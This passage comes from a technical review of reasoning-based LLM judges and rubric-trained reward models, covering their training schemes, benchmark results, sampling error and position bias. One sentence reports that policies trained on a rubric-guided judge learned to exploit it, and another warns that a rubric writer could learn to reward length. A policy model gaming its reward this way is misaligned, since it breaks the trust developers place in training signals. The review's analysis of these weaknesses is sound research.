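| GRPO, rubric for every task | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| GRPO, rubric or solution | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full RM-R1, with the stronger models' traces | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

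The results are too weak to show that task classification and the stronger models' traces are both indispensable, as Chen and colleagues conclude. Reinforcement learning with the plain prompt accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained overall. Rubrics add 0.6 and the option of solving the problem adds 0.7, both less than the sampling error of a difference between two averages, which is about 0.9. Solving the problem first does seem to help on reasoning tasks, as one would expect. The reasoning score rose by 2.1 points when the judge stopped writing rubrics for those tasks, and this category has enough pairs that chance is an unlikely explanation.

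Other versions of RM-R1 start from models that DeepSeek had already taught to reason with 800,000 examples. Their prompt does not prescribe a rubric or a solution. At 32B, the unstructured judge averages 81.5 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 81.2 for the structured one. It scores 4.8 points higher on RM-Bench but 3.2 points lower on RMB. At 7B, the structured judge leads by 4.7 points on average. The starting models differ too much for a clean comparison, but these results are consistent with prescribed structure helping most when a judge has not yet learned to reason well by itself.

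In one printed pair of traces, the judge with the better rubric reaches the right verdict partly through a factual error. The user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A 14B judge trained only by reinforcement learning writes a rubric about relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and wrongly prefers answer A, a long bare list. RM-R1 gives accuracy the highest weight and picks answer B, which matches the label. But it does so partly because it considers vision loss an atypical symptom, when damage to the retina is a well-known complication of the disease.

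### Different structures under the same training

In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of reasoning in a more controlled experiment. They trained judges from one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 9,000 examples for fine-tuning and 21,000 for GRPO. Their baseline, Base-GRM, apparently learned from ordinary written judgements. The other judges learned from judgements that a language model had reorganised into units, each with a criterion, an assessment and a provisional verdict.

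For the "breadth" format, the team sampled several judgements of the same pair and merged their criteria into one list. For the "depth" format, the model solved the task, then reassessed up to about three criteria in light of its solution. A third judge, Mix-GRM, learned the breadth format on questions of preference and the depth format on questions with correct answers. The table gives average accuracy after GRPO for each kind of question, using pairs from five benchmarks.

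| Judge | Preference | Correctness | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base-GRM | 68.9 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| Breadth only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| Depth only | 71.0 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| Mix-GRM | 72.6 | 78.7 | 75.7 |

A broad list of criteria improves performance on preference judgements by 2.1 points but lowers it on correctness by 4.9 points. EvalPlanner's test of plan types had a similar result. Judges trained on mathematics problems did worse with lists of criteria than with plans that could take any form. Imposing one structure on every task can evidently do harm, and reinforcement learning did not correct that harm here.

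Mix-GRM's 3-point lead over the baseline is the clearest evidence that a suitable structure can help under the same reinforcement learning. Some of the lead may instead come from its fine-tuning examples containing more information than the baseline's, since a merged list draws on several sampled judgements and a depth trace includes a worked solution. The format also mixes criteria with assessments and doesn't put a complete plan first. The result therefore supports matching the content of the reasoning to the task, which an EvalPlanner judge is free to do, more than it supports separating a plan from its execution.

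### Judges with reasoning switched off

The evidence that reasoning helps judges is stronger than the evidence for any particular reasoning structure. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, turning on reasoning in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 60.1% to 78.8% on harder chat questions and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning questions. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose by only 1 point, to 96.1%. Giving the non-reasoning judge a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped less, raising accuracy to 70.3% on harder chat and 85.7% on reasoning questions. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, reasoning added 8.9 points.

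Switching reasoning off in a model trained to use it may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Chen and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning two 32B judges on the same 9,000 or so pairs, one to give only verdicts and the other to write out its reasoning. The reasoning judge scored 0.2 points higher on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. EvalPlanner's own comparison with a verdict-only judge used only RewardBench, where Chen and colleagues found almost no difference, so it may have missed gains that would appear on other benchmarks.

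The benefit of reasoning also depends on the size of the model and the type of question. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that assess answers about images, found that reasoning helped smaller models more. At around 30 billion parameters, it made no significant difference to InternVL3.5. It improved Qwen3-VL's verdicts on reasoning tasks but slightly worsened them on open-ended ones. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of Chinese legal comparisons, found that reasoning usually improved accuracy and that no particular language was consistently better to reason in.

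Giving a non-reasoning judge a good plan doesn't appear to fully substitute for reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a stronger model wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the judge used it without reasoning. Policies trained on that judge's rewards still learned to exploit the judge.

Results for the same model can also vary considerably with how it is tested. The DeepSeek team found that DeepSeek-R1, a large general-purpose reasoning model, scored only 84.9 on RewardBench, and inferred that long reasoning adds little to general judging. Whitehouse and colleagues measured the same model at 90.6. The biggest difference was in safety, where they measured 86.4 and the DeepSeek team measured 73.3. The DeepSeek team used a sample of only 300 pairs, but the sampling error of roughly 2 points is too small to easily explain the gap. Differences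 in the prompt and scoring method probably explain much of the rest, which is a reason to distrust small differences between judges when their scores come from different papers.

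## Training the plan writer and the judge separately

A judge can reach a wrong verdict because its plan was bad or because it applied a good plan badly. A reward based only on the verdict doesn't distinguish the two failures. This is a credit assignment problem. In 2026, several teams addressed it by giving the plan its own reward, usually with one model writing the plan and another carrying it out.

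### The credit problem

Suppose a judge writes two plans for the triangle problem, where answer A is right, and executes each plan four times.

| Plan | Verdicts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound (reference solution of 76 degrees) | A, A, A, B | 75% |
| Faulty (reference solution of 166 degrees) | A, B, B, B | 25% |

If GRPO treated these as eight ordinary traces, with an advantage of +1 for each correct one and −1 for each incorrect one, training would favor the sound plan, whose advantages would total +2, against −2 for the other. But in ordinary GRPO the model writes a new plan for every trace and executes it only once, so one faulty execution can cause training to penalize a good plan.

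Developers can reduce the problem by holding the judge fixed and rewarding each plan for the verdicts it leads to:

R(z) = (1/n) · Σ_k 1[y_k = y*]

Here z is the plan, n is the number of executions, y_k is the verdict of execution k, and y* is the label. The bracket equals 1 when y_k matches y* and 0 otherwise. The sound plan scores 0.75 and the faulty one 0.25, so training favours the sound plan despite its failed execution.

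To train the judge, developers instead hold the plan fixed and compare its executions with each other. Of the sound plan's four executions, the failed one has an advantage of −1.73 and the other three have +0.58 each. The calculation doesn't include the plan's own probability.

Executing each plan more times makes its reward more reliable. If a sound plan works 75% of the time and a faulty one 25%, executing each once ranks them correctly only 56% of the time, and most of the other cases are ties. Executing each four times ranks them correctly 89% of the time.

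Even a perfect estimate would measure only how well a plan helps this judge match this label. A plan can earn the reward by coincidence, for example if it lists a table as a criterion and the better answer happens to contain one. Such coincidences tend to average out over many pairs if the plan writer can't see the answers, but a consistent bias in the labels remains.

### Rubric-ARM

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. One copy reads only the instruction and writes a rubric. The other reads the instruction, the rubric and both answers, checks each criterion and picks a winner. In EvalPlanner's notation, the plans (here, the rubrics) again come from p(z | x), in use as well as in training.

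The training of this system, called Rubric-ARM, has four steps:

1. Both models learn by imitation from synthetic rubrics and judgements, following the OpenRubrics method.
2. The team freezes the rubric writer and trains the judge with GRPO. The writer produces one rubric per instruction, which the team stores and reuses, and the judge writes seven traces for each pair of answers. A trace earns a reward for the right verdict and another for its format, which must address every criterion, justify the decision and state it.
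3. The team freezes the judge and trains the rubric writer with GRPO. The writer samples six rubrics per instruction, and the judge executes each one once, always choosing the most probable next token. A rubric earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The team repeats steps 2 and 3 on new data, for three rounds in total.

One example shows how a good rubric helps. A user talks about the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. JudgeLRM, a judge that works without a rubric, chose an answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first hard rule required an answer to address whether a thumb war is violent, so its judge rejected that answer.

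The two models take turns training because each is part of the other's training environment. If both changed at once, a rubric that worked in one step might fail in the next simply because the judge had changed.

Xu and colleagues train the judge first because they expect the rubric writer's training signal to be noisier. In their analysis, part of that noise is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge reaches the right verdict with a given rubric. This factor is 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, so a better judge gives a less noisy signal. The analysis fits the procedure only loosely, because it assumes that the judge samples its verdicts. In step 3 the judge always picks the most probable token, so its verdict on a given rubric doesn't vary. That removes the random noise, but a rubric's reward then depends on a single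 execution, which may not be typical.

Rubric-ARM averages 74.8 over ten benchmark categories. An untrained Qwen 3 with the same two-step prompt averages 58.9, and Rubric-RM, a pair of models trained only by imitation on OpenRubrics, averages 70.1. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add four or five points over imitation alone.

Two ablations, each removing or changing one part of the method, produced lower averages. Most of the difference comes from the precise-instructions category of RewardBench 2.

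| Version | All ten categories | Precise instructions | Average of the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 41.9 | 78.4 |
| Rubric writer trained before the judge | 72.4 | 24.4 | 77.6 |
| No format reward | 72.6 | 25.6 | 77.8 |

In RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Both altered versions scored near that level on precise instructions. Taking a vote over five judgements brought their scores back up to 39.4 and 43.8, which suggests unstable verdicts more than a missing ability. On the other nine categories, each change lowered the score by less than a point. Neither ablation trains both models at once, so the support for training them in turn comes mainly from the theoretical argument.

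### Scoring answers one at a time

Rubric-ARM's judge compares two answers, which is awkward when training a policy requires a score for each answer. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the alternating scheme but has the judge assess each answer separately. Six of its eight authors had worked on Rubric-ARM.

The judge marks each criterion as true or false. Simply counting the true ones produces many ties, so the team uses the judge's confidence instead. For criterion k, the score is the probability of the word "true" minus the probability of "false":

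d_k = p_k(true) − p_k(false)

The answer's total is the weighted average of these values, with a weight of 3 for a hard rule and 1 for a principle.

Suppose a rubric has one hard rule and one principle, and the judge marks both as true for two answers. Counting the "true" marks gives a tie. If the judge's probabilities of "true" are 95% and 60% for answer A, subtracting the probabilities of "false" gives 0.9 and 0.2, and the total is (3 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 4, or 0.725. For answer B, the probabilities are 80% and 90%, so the total is (3 × 0.6 + 0.8) / 4, or 0.65. Answer A wins because the judge is surer that it meets the hard rule, which has three times the weight of the principle.

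The evidence is mixed on whether this confidence is informative. On InfoBench, a set of detailed instructions, the probabilities broke 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, a similar benchmark, they broke 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 for random numbers. Jiang and colleagues point out that using random numbers also made many correct verdicts wrong. But that control replaced every score, and a fairer one would replace only tied scores.

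The training data contain only pairwise labels, so the team has to turn them into rewards for single scores. The judge scores each answer several times. A score for the better answer gets a reward of 1 if it is above the worse answer's average, and a score for the worse answer gets 1 if it is below the better answer's average. For example, suppose the better answer gets scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the worse one gets 0.65, 0.4 and 0.3. The averages are 0.6 and 0.45. All three scores for the better answer get the reward because they exceed 0.45. The worse answer's scores of 0.4 and 0.3 also get it, but 0.65 does not because it exceeds 0.6.

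Comparing with an average gives a steadier signal than comparing single scores. If random variation in the scores follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the answers' true scores differ by Δ, the chance of a correct comparison is

J_n = Φ( Δ / (σ · √(1 + 1/n)) )

where n is the number of scores per answer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, this chance is 76% with one score per answer and 82% with six.

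A rubric receives a reward of +1 if the frozen judge scores the better answer higher when using it, and −1 otherwise. When the successful rubrics for an instruction average at least five criteria, the shortest receives 1.1 instead of 1. Removing this bonus lowered the average score from 73.1 to 72.3, a small difference that could be due to variation between training runs.

An untrained Qwen 3 that scores answers separately averages 57.3 on the same ten categories as Rubric-ARM. Imitation raises this average to 69.3, and reinforcement learning raises it to 73.1. The pairwise Rubric-ARM still scores 1.7 points higher, but RUBRIC-ARROW gives each answer its own score.

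### Several plans and several executions

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) is closest to the worked example with two plans, because it executes each plan more than once. A single model with 4 billion parameters writes criteria from the instruction alone, then scores one answer from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. It may adjust the score for something the criteria miss.

Before training, the team used a larger model, Qwen3-Max, to test whether criteria are better when written without seeing the answers. Criteria written from the instruction alone did better than criteria written with an answer visible, by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 1.0 on RewardBench 2 and 1.5 on RM-Bench. These benchmarks have two, four and six answers per prompt, so the benefit may grow with the number of answers, though they differ in other ways too. A plausible explanation is that a judge that writes new criteria for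 each answer holds each one to a different standard.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes four sets of criteria per instruction and applies each set twice to each answer. Suppose that under one set, the better answer scores 8 and 7, and the worse answer scores 7.5 and 6. The better answer has the higher score in three of the four possible comparisons, so the criteria receive a reward of 0.75. Each score is also rewarded in this way. The 8 is higher than both of the worse answer's scores and receives 1, while the 7 is higher than only one and receives 0.5.

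Hu and colleagues calculate advantages separately for the criteria, the evaluations of the better answer and the evaluations of the worse one. But each group of evaluations includes scores made under all four sets of criteria. A careful evaluation made under bad criteria is therefore still compared with evaluations made under good ones, and is partly penalized for the bad criteria.

The team also varied the number of samples. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

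| Sets of criteria | Evaluations per answer for each set | Traces per pair | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 72.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 75.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 77.4 |

With about 20 traces, CE-RM did better by sampling more sets of criteria and fewer evaluations. EvalPlanner had the opposite result, with extra executions helping more than extra plans. The difference makes sense if CE-RM's training improves plans directly while EvalPlanner's DPO doesn't. A single set of criteria receives no training signal because there is no other set to compare it with. Four sets with one evaluation each did slightly worse than two sets with two each, perhaps because one evaluation gives too rough an estimate of a plan's quality.

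Hu and colleagues conclude that improving the criteria matters more than improving the evaluations, but another test in their paper suggests the opposite. The model averaged 76.5 on three benchmarks after imitation training alone and 81.1 after reinforcement learning. When the fully trained model used criteria from the imitation-trained version, it still averaged 80.0. Better evaluations therefore account for about 3.5 of the 4.6 points gained, and better criteria for 1.1.

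### Rubrics for a small judge

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, use a frozen judge with only 1.7 billion parameters, so any improvement in its verdicts has to come from the rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the rubrics and is also the policy that learns from the resulting scores, alternating between the two roles every 50 training steps.

A rubric's reward depends on how far apart the judge scores two answers:

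R = 0.7 · (s⁺ − s⁻) + 0.3 · F

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the judge's scores, from 0 to 1, for the preferred and rejected answers. F is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 if it doesn't. A valid rubric that leads to scores of 0.8 and 0.3 earns 0.65. Without the format term, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%.

The preference pairs need no human labels. In one method, an answer from the current model counts as better than one from an earlier stage of training. This is risky because if the model has learned to write longer answers without improving them, the rubric writer will learn to reward length.

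Training made the rubrics more concrete. The share of criteria that mention a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, and the share with only a label fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. For one geometry problem, the rubric put 80% of its weight on whether the answer gives a maximum area of 144. A small judge can check that value much more easily than a proof, but the rubric writer has to solve the problem correctly first.

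Li and colleagues also tested the finished rubrics with judges that were not used in training. The table compares these rubrics on RewardBench 2 with rubrics the same Qwen model wrote before training. The last two columns leave out the benchmark's "Ties" category, which covers questions with several equally good answers.

| Judge | Untrained rubrics | Trained rubrics | Untrained, without Ties | Trained, without Ties |
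| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2 | 46.0 | 29.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 62.4 | 43.6 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 | 43.9 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 28.7 | 29.3 | 30.0 |

The rubrics transfer very well to a larger judge from the same family. OLMo's whole gain comes from the Ties category, and Mistral has no overall gain. Mistral improved on JudgeBench from 24.6% to 35.7%, but choosing randomly between two answers would score 50%. The low scores suggest that ties or unusable outputs counted as errors, and the trained rubrics may mainly have reduced the number of such outputs.

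Training the rubric writer with five small judges at once gave mixed results. One version rewarded rubrics for the judges' votes and their agreement with each other, and raised OLMo's JudgeBench average from 40.2 to 46.2. Two versions that rewarded the gap between scores did worse with OLMo than a rubric writer trained with a single judge. The quality of a plan apparently depends partly on which judge uses it.

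### ReVeR

Liu and Wang, who had also worked on Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW, released ReVeR in October 2026. It combines a rubric writer and a judge, each with 4 billion parameters. The rubric writer reads only the instruction. It reasons about what the user wants and how an answer could fail, then writes a list of hard rules and principles. The judge assesses one answer at a time and can run short Python programs for checks that language models often get wrong by reading alone, such as counting words or looking for a forbidden term.

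A hard rule scores 0 or 1, and a principle scores a whole number from 0 to 100. The formula for an answer's total is

S = Σ_i h_i + (1 / (101 · m)) · Σ_j q_j

where h_i is the score for hard rule i, q_j is the score for principle j, and m is the number of principles. Dividing by 101 keeps the second part below 1, so no amount of quality can make up for a broken hard rule.

Suppose a rubric has two hard rules and two principles.

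| Answer | Hard rules met | Principle scores | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 40 and 20 | 2 + 60/202 = 2.30 |
| B | 1 | 100 and 100 | 1 + 200/202 = 1.99 |
| C | 2 | 90 and 70 | 2 + 160/202 = 2.79 |

Answer C wins, and B comes last despite its perfect scores on the principles. RUBRIC-ARROW's weighted average doesn't guarantee this order, because four principles can outweigh one hard rule. ReVeR's strict ranking suits instructions with firm requirements, but a mistaken hard rule can badly distort the result. The principles are also weak tie-breakers. About 41% of benchmark pairs tied on the hard rules, and in those pairs the better answer scored higher on the principles only 58% to 59% of the time.

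The plan writer and the judge first learned by imitating a larger teacher model on ReVeR-Traces. The judge was therefore trained with rubrics written by the teacher, but in use it receives rubrics written by the student plan writer. Liu and colleagues avoided this mismatch in CDRRM by using rubrics from the student to generate the judge's training examples.

Liu and Wang then froze the judge and trained the rubric writer with GRPO on 7,118 labelled pairs, with five rubrics for each pair. A rubric received a reward of 1 if the better answer scored strictly higher, and 0 for a tie, a reversal or invalid output. They didn't retrain the judge afterwards, whereas Rubric-ARM does.

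| System | Average accuracy over eleven categories |
| --- | --- |
| ReVeR's base model, untrained | 57.0 |
| CE-RM-4B | 64.0 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 66.3 |
| ReVeR after imitation | 68.1 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 69.1 |
| ReVeR's teacher | 71.7 |

Imitation accounts for 11.1 points of the improvement and reinforcement learning for only 1.0. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 5.1 points on JudgeBench's knowledge questions but lowered it by 5.7 points on a RewardBench 2 category that tests whether answers stay on topic. With five judgements per answer, the gap between the versions with and without reinforcement learning shrinks to 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning also made the rubrics agree less with ones written by experts.

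ReVeR's lead over Rubric-ARM comes entirely from instruction following. On the four categories that test it, ReVeR averages 69.1 and Rubric-ARM 57.3. On the other seven, Rubric-ARM leads 71.5 to 69.2, although it has no access to code. ReVeR started from a newer Qwen model and learned from a much stronger teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its design.

### Letting the judge reject a plan

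A trained plan writer will still write some bad plans. *C2* (2026) trains the judge to recognise them. It trains the rubric writer with DPO on pairs of helpful and misleading rubrics, and separately trains the judge with GRPO, rewarding it for the right verdict, the right format and correctly labelling the rubric as helpful or misleading. At inference, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and asks for a new verdict without one. This limits the damage from bad plans but requires an extra call, and it works only if the judge can spot a misleading rubric without knowing which answer is better.

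### Comparing the designs

In all five main systems, the plan writer sees only the instruction when in use, but the examples it learned from differ. Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW start from OpenRubrics, whose criteria may reflect particular answers. CE-RM and ReVeR learned from criteria that their teachers wrote without seeing the answers. EvoLM's rubric writer had no teacher.

| System | Answers the judge sees | Judge while the plan writer trains | What earns a plan its reward | Model calls to rank ten answers |
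| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric-ARM | Two | Frozen, then trained in turn | One correct verdict | 46 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | One | Frozen, then trained in turn | Higher score for the better answer, with a bonus for brevity | 11 |
| CE-RM | One | Same model, trained together | Share of score comparisons that the better answer wins | 11 |
| EvoLM | One | Never trained | Gap between the two scores, plus valid format | 11 |
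| ReVeR | One | Frozen after imitation | Strictly higher score for the better answer | 11 |

The total of 46 includes one rubric and one comparison of every pair. Comparing each pair in both orders would raise it to 91. If a developer only needs the best answer, nine comparisons are enough and the totals are similar.

Longer outputs also make judging slower. Xu and colleagues report that Rubric-ARM took 33.5 seconds to judge 100 prompts, and Jiang and colleagues report 28.4 seconds for RUBRIC-ARROW on 100 samples. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which writes long reasoning, took 260 seconds, but that figure comes from an earlier paper and may reflect a different set-up. RUBRIC-ARROW allows at most 512 tokens for a rubric and 1,024 for each judgement, so judging ten answers with one rubric takes fewer than 11,000 tokens. The traces that ReVeR was trained to imitate have a median of about 2,000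 tokens for a rubric and 3,100 for a judgement. At those lengths, judging ten answers would take about 33,000 tokens, and running up to three programs for each answer would add more time.

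## What the benchmark scores show

EvalPlanner had the highest RewardBench score of any reasoning judge in early 2025, but its lead was small enough that it could be due to chance. It improved on its seed models by much more than that on some benchmarks, but not at all on others.

### A lead of half a point

Saha and colleagues trained one version of EvalPlanner from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and another from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows RewardBench scores for the first version, the model it was trained from, and the closest competing models.

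| Judge | Labelled answer pairs | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (seed) | None | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 20,000 | 90.0 | 96.9 | 85.1 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 680,000 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 91.6 | 97.6 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 80,000 | 93.3 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
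| LMUnit | 84,000 | 93.4 | – | – | – | – |
| EvalPlanner | 22,000 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

The version built on the newer Llama scored 93.8. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 88.2.

The overall score is the plain average of the four category scores, so its standard error is

SE = ¼ · √( Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c) / n_c )

where p_c is the accuracy in category c and n_c is the number of pairs in it. Lambert and colleagues give the sizes as 358 for chat, 456 for harder chat, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning. For EvalPlanner the formula gives 0.5 points, so a 95% range runs from about 92.9 to 94.9 and includes both LMUnit and Skywork-Critic. The standard error of the difference between two such judges is about 0.7 points if their mistakes are independent, and perhaps 0.5 if they find many of the same pairs difficult. Two equally good judges would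 therefore differ by half a point or more between a third and a half of the time.

EvalPlanner leads Skywork-Critic by 0.6 points because it judges about three more pairs correctly in chat and seven more in harder chat. Weighting all 2,985 pairs equally would cut the lead to about 0.3 points.

Differences in set-up can matter more than this. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran several of these judges under one protocol. Skywork-Critic and the Self-Taught Evaluator both scored 90.5 on RewardBench, though they were 3.3 points apart in Saha and colleagues' table. Skywork-Critic's score was almost 3 points lower than in that table, and the Self-Taught Evaluator's was half a point higher.

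EvalPlanner's advantage in training data is larger. It matched the scores of judges trained on about four to thirty times as many labelled answer pairs, and it needed no human labels. It didn't reduce computation by as much, because the team sampled about 40 traces for each pair.

### Gains over the seed models

Comparing each EvalPlanner with the model it started from holds size and architecture constant. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval use position-consistent accuracy.

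| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 seed | EvalPlanner from it | Llama 3.3 seed | EvalPlanner from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 |
| PPE Correctness | – | 68.0 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| PPE Preference | – | 65.8 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

About half of the RewardBench gain over the Llama 3.1 seed model comes from the harder chat category, where accuracy rose from 70.2% to 89.4%. As with the Self-Taught Evaluator, this part of the gain is weaker evidence that the judge can spot unfamiliar mistakes, because many of the category's response pairs contain the same kind of error as the training data.

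RM-Bench provides better evidence. Training raised the Llama 3.3 seed model's accuracy from 64.8 to 84.3 on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but only from 77.5 to 81.1 on easy ones. The trained model, EvalPlanner, is evidently less influenced by style. Training may even have overcorrected slightly, since accuracy is now higher when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one.

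The 4.5-point gain on PPE Correctness is many times the sampling error. The gain is largest on mathematics (73.1 to 81.7) and general knowledge (72.1 to 78.4), and smallest on coding (59.6 to 62.2) and instruction following (62.3 to 64.3). The mathematics questions and EvalPlanner's mathematical training problems both come from the MATH dataset, so familiarity with the type of problem probably helped.

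Scores on PPE Preference, which records the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, didn't improve. The training labels mark answers as better because they address the right request or reach the right result, but people also choose based on taste. There may be little room to improve in any case. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older human preference sets to 60–70%. In tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, even DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored only 68.0 on PPE Preference.

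On FollowBenchEval, the version built on Llama 3.3 gained 13.2 points, or 27 of the 205 pairs, which is probably more than chance. If the gain came from planning for several constraints at once, it should grow with the number of constraints. The gain was 17 points for instructions with one constraint, 8 for those with four and 12 for those with five. Each group has only about 40 pairs, so these figures are rough, but the gain does not appear to grow with the number of constraints.

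On JudgeBench, the model trained from Llama 3.1 had a net gain of two correct pairs out of 350 over its seed. Its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 50.0% on reasoning questions but fell from 53.9% to 48.1% on knowledge questions. Training on the same answer pairs had a quite different effect on the closely related Llama 3.3 seed, which gained 8 points overall, about twice the standard error of the difference.

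### The small version

Saha and colleagues also trained an EvalPlanner with 8 billion parameters. It scored 83.0 on RewardBench, close to the untrained Llama-3.1-70B, and they concluded that it matches larger models. The category scores look less impressive:

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (seed) | 69.5 | 92.7 | 46.1 | 64.4 | 74.7 |
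| EvalPlanner 8B | 83.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 79.3 |

The harder chat category accounts for 9.5 of the 13.5 points gained overall. On ordinary chat, the easiest category for the seed model, EvalPlanner got about 26 more pairs wrong than the seed model did.

The small judge scored slightly below its seed model on both parts of PPE, and its 53.0 on PPE Correctness is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. But it gained 14 points on RM-Bench and 15 on FollowBenchEval, so the training improved its scores on more than RewardBench. The claim that it matches models nearly nine times its size holds only for the RewardBench total. On PPE Correctness, the untrained Llama-3.3-70B scores 65.7, almost 13 points higher than the small judge.

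### One order or both

The small judge's JudgeBench results depend heavily on the order of the answers. The table shows the figures that Whitehouse and colleagues report, along with the average across the two orders.

| Judge | Original order | Swapped order | Average | Right in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4 | 42.3 | 54.9 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 38.2 | 62.8 | 50.5 | 30.3 |
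| J1 8B | 63.1 | 51.4 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| J1 70B | 68.9 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 60.0 |

EvalPlanner 8B scores 38% with the two responses in one order and 63% with them in the other, so a team that tested only one order could report either figure. The average, 50.5%, is about what guessing would give.

Such a wide gap between orders can appear only if the judge is biased towards one position and the better answer appears more often in one position than the other. Every judge saw the same pairs, but Llama did better in the original order and EvalPlanner did better in the swapped one, so training reversed the bias.

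EvalPlanner 8B judged 40.4% of the pairs correctly in exactly one of the two response orders, but Whitehouse and colleagues report that its verdict flipped on 30.5%. The difference of about 10 percentage points may come from pairs where it gave no readable verdict in one of the orders.

On PPE Correctness, similar scores in the two orders can hide a judge's preference for one position. EvalPlanner 8B scored 53.0 in one order and 52.4 in the other, but it was right in both on only 37.3% of pairs. The better answer presumably comes first about half the time, so the effects of the preference cancel out in each score.

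The small EvalPlanner judge beats its seed on this benchmark by the stricter measure, the share of pairs judged correctly both times, with 37.3% against 30.2%. Training made its verdicts more consistent but not more accurate on average, because the share of pairs it failed both times also rose, from 21.4% to 31.9%.

Larger judges are more consistent, especially on easier pairs. When Qian and colleagues required the right verdict in both orders, Skywork-Critic's score fell from 90.5 to 88.9 on RewardBench and from 65.8 to 54.7 on JudgeBench. The untrained Llama-3.3-70B fell further, from 84.5 to 79.8 and from 63.1 to 46.9. Single-order scores therefore understate how much training helped Skywork-Critic. *LegalRewardBench* runs each pair in both orders and averages the scores. This keeps the choice of order from affecting the score, but it gives partial credit when a verdict flips.

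### Comparing pairwise and pointwise J1

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that their pointwise judge outperforms their pairwise judge on position-consistent accuracy. Their figures show this at 8B, but the measure favours pointwise judging. A pairwise judge has to be right in both orders of the two responses, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. A pointwise judge has to get only one comparison of scores right, which guessing would achieve close to 50% of the time.

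A fairer comparison uses a coin flip to settle the result when the pairwise judge's two verdicts conflict or the pointwise judge's scores tie. The pairwise judge's expected accuracy is then the average of its accuracy in the two orders. Both methods use two model calls per pair.

| Benchmark and size | Pairwise, right in both orders | Pointwise, ties count as wrong | Pairwise, coin for conflicts | Pointwise, coin for ties |
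| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Correctness, 8B | 39.1 | 53.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | 61.2 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 42.0 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 60.0 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

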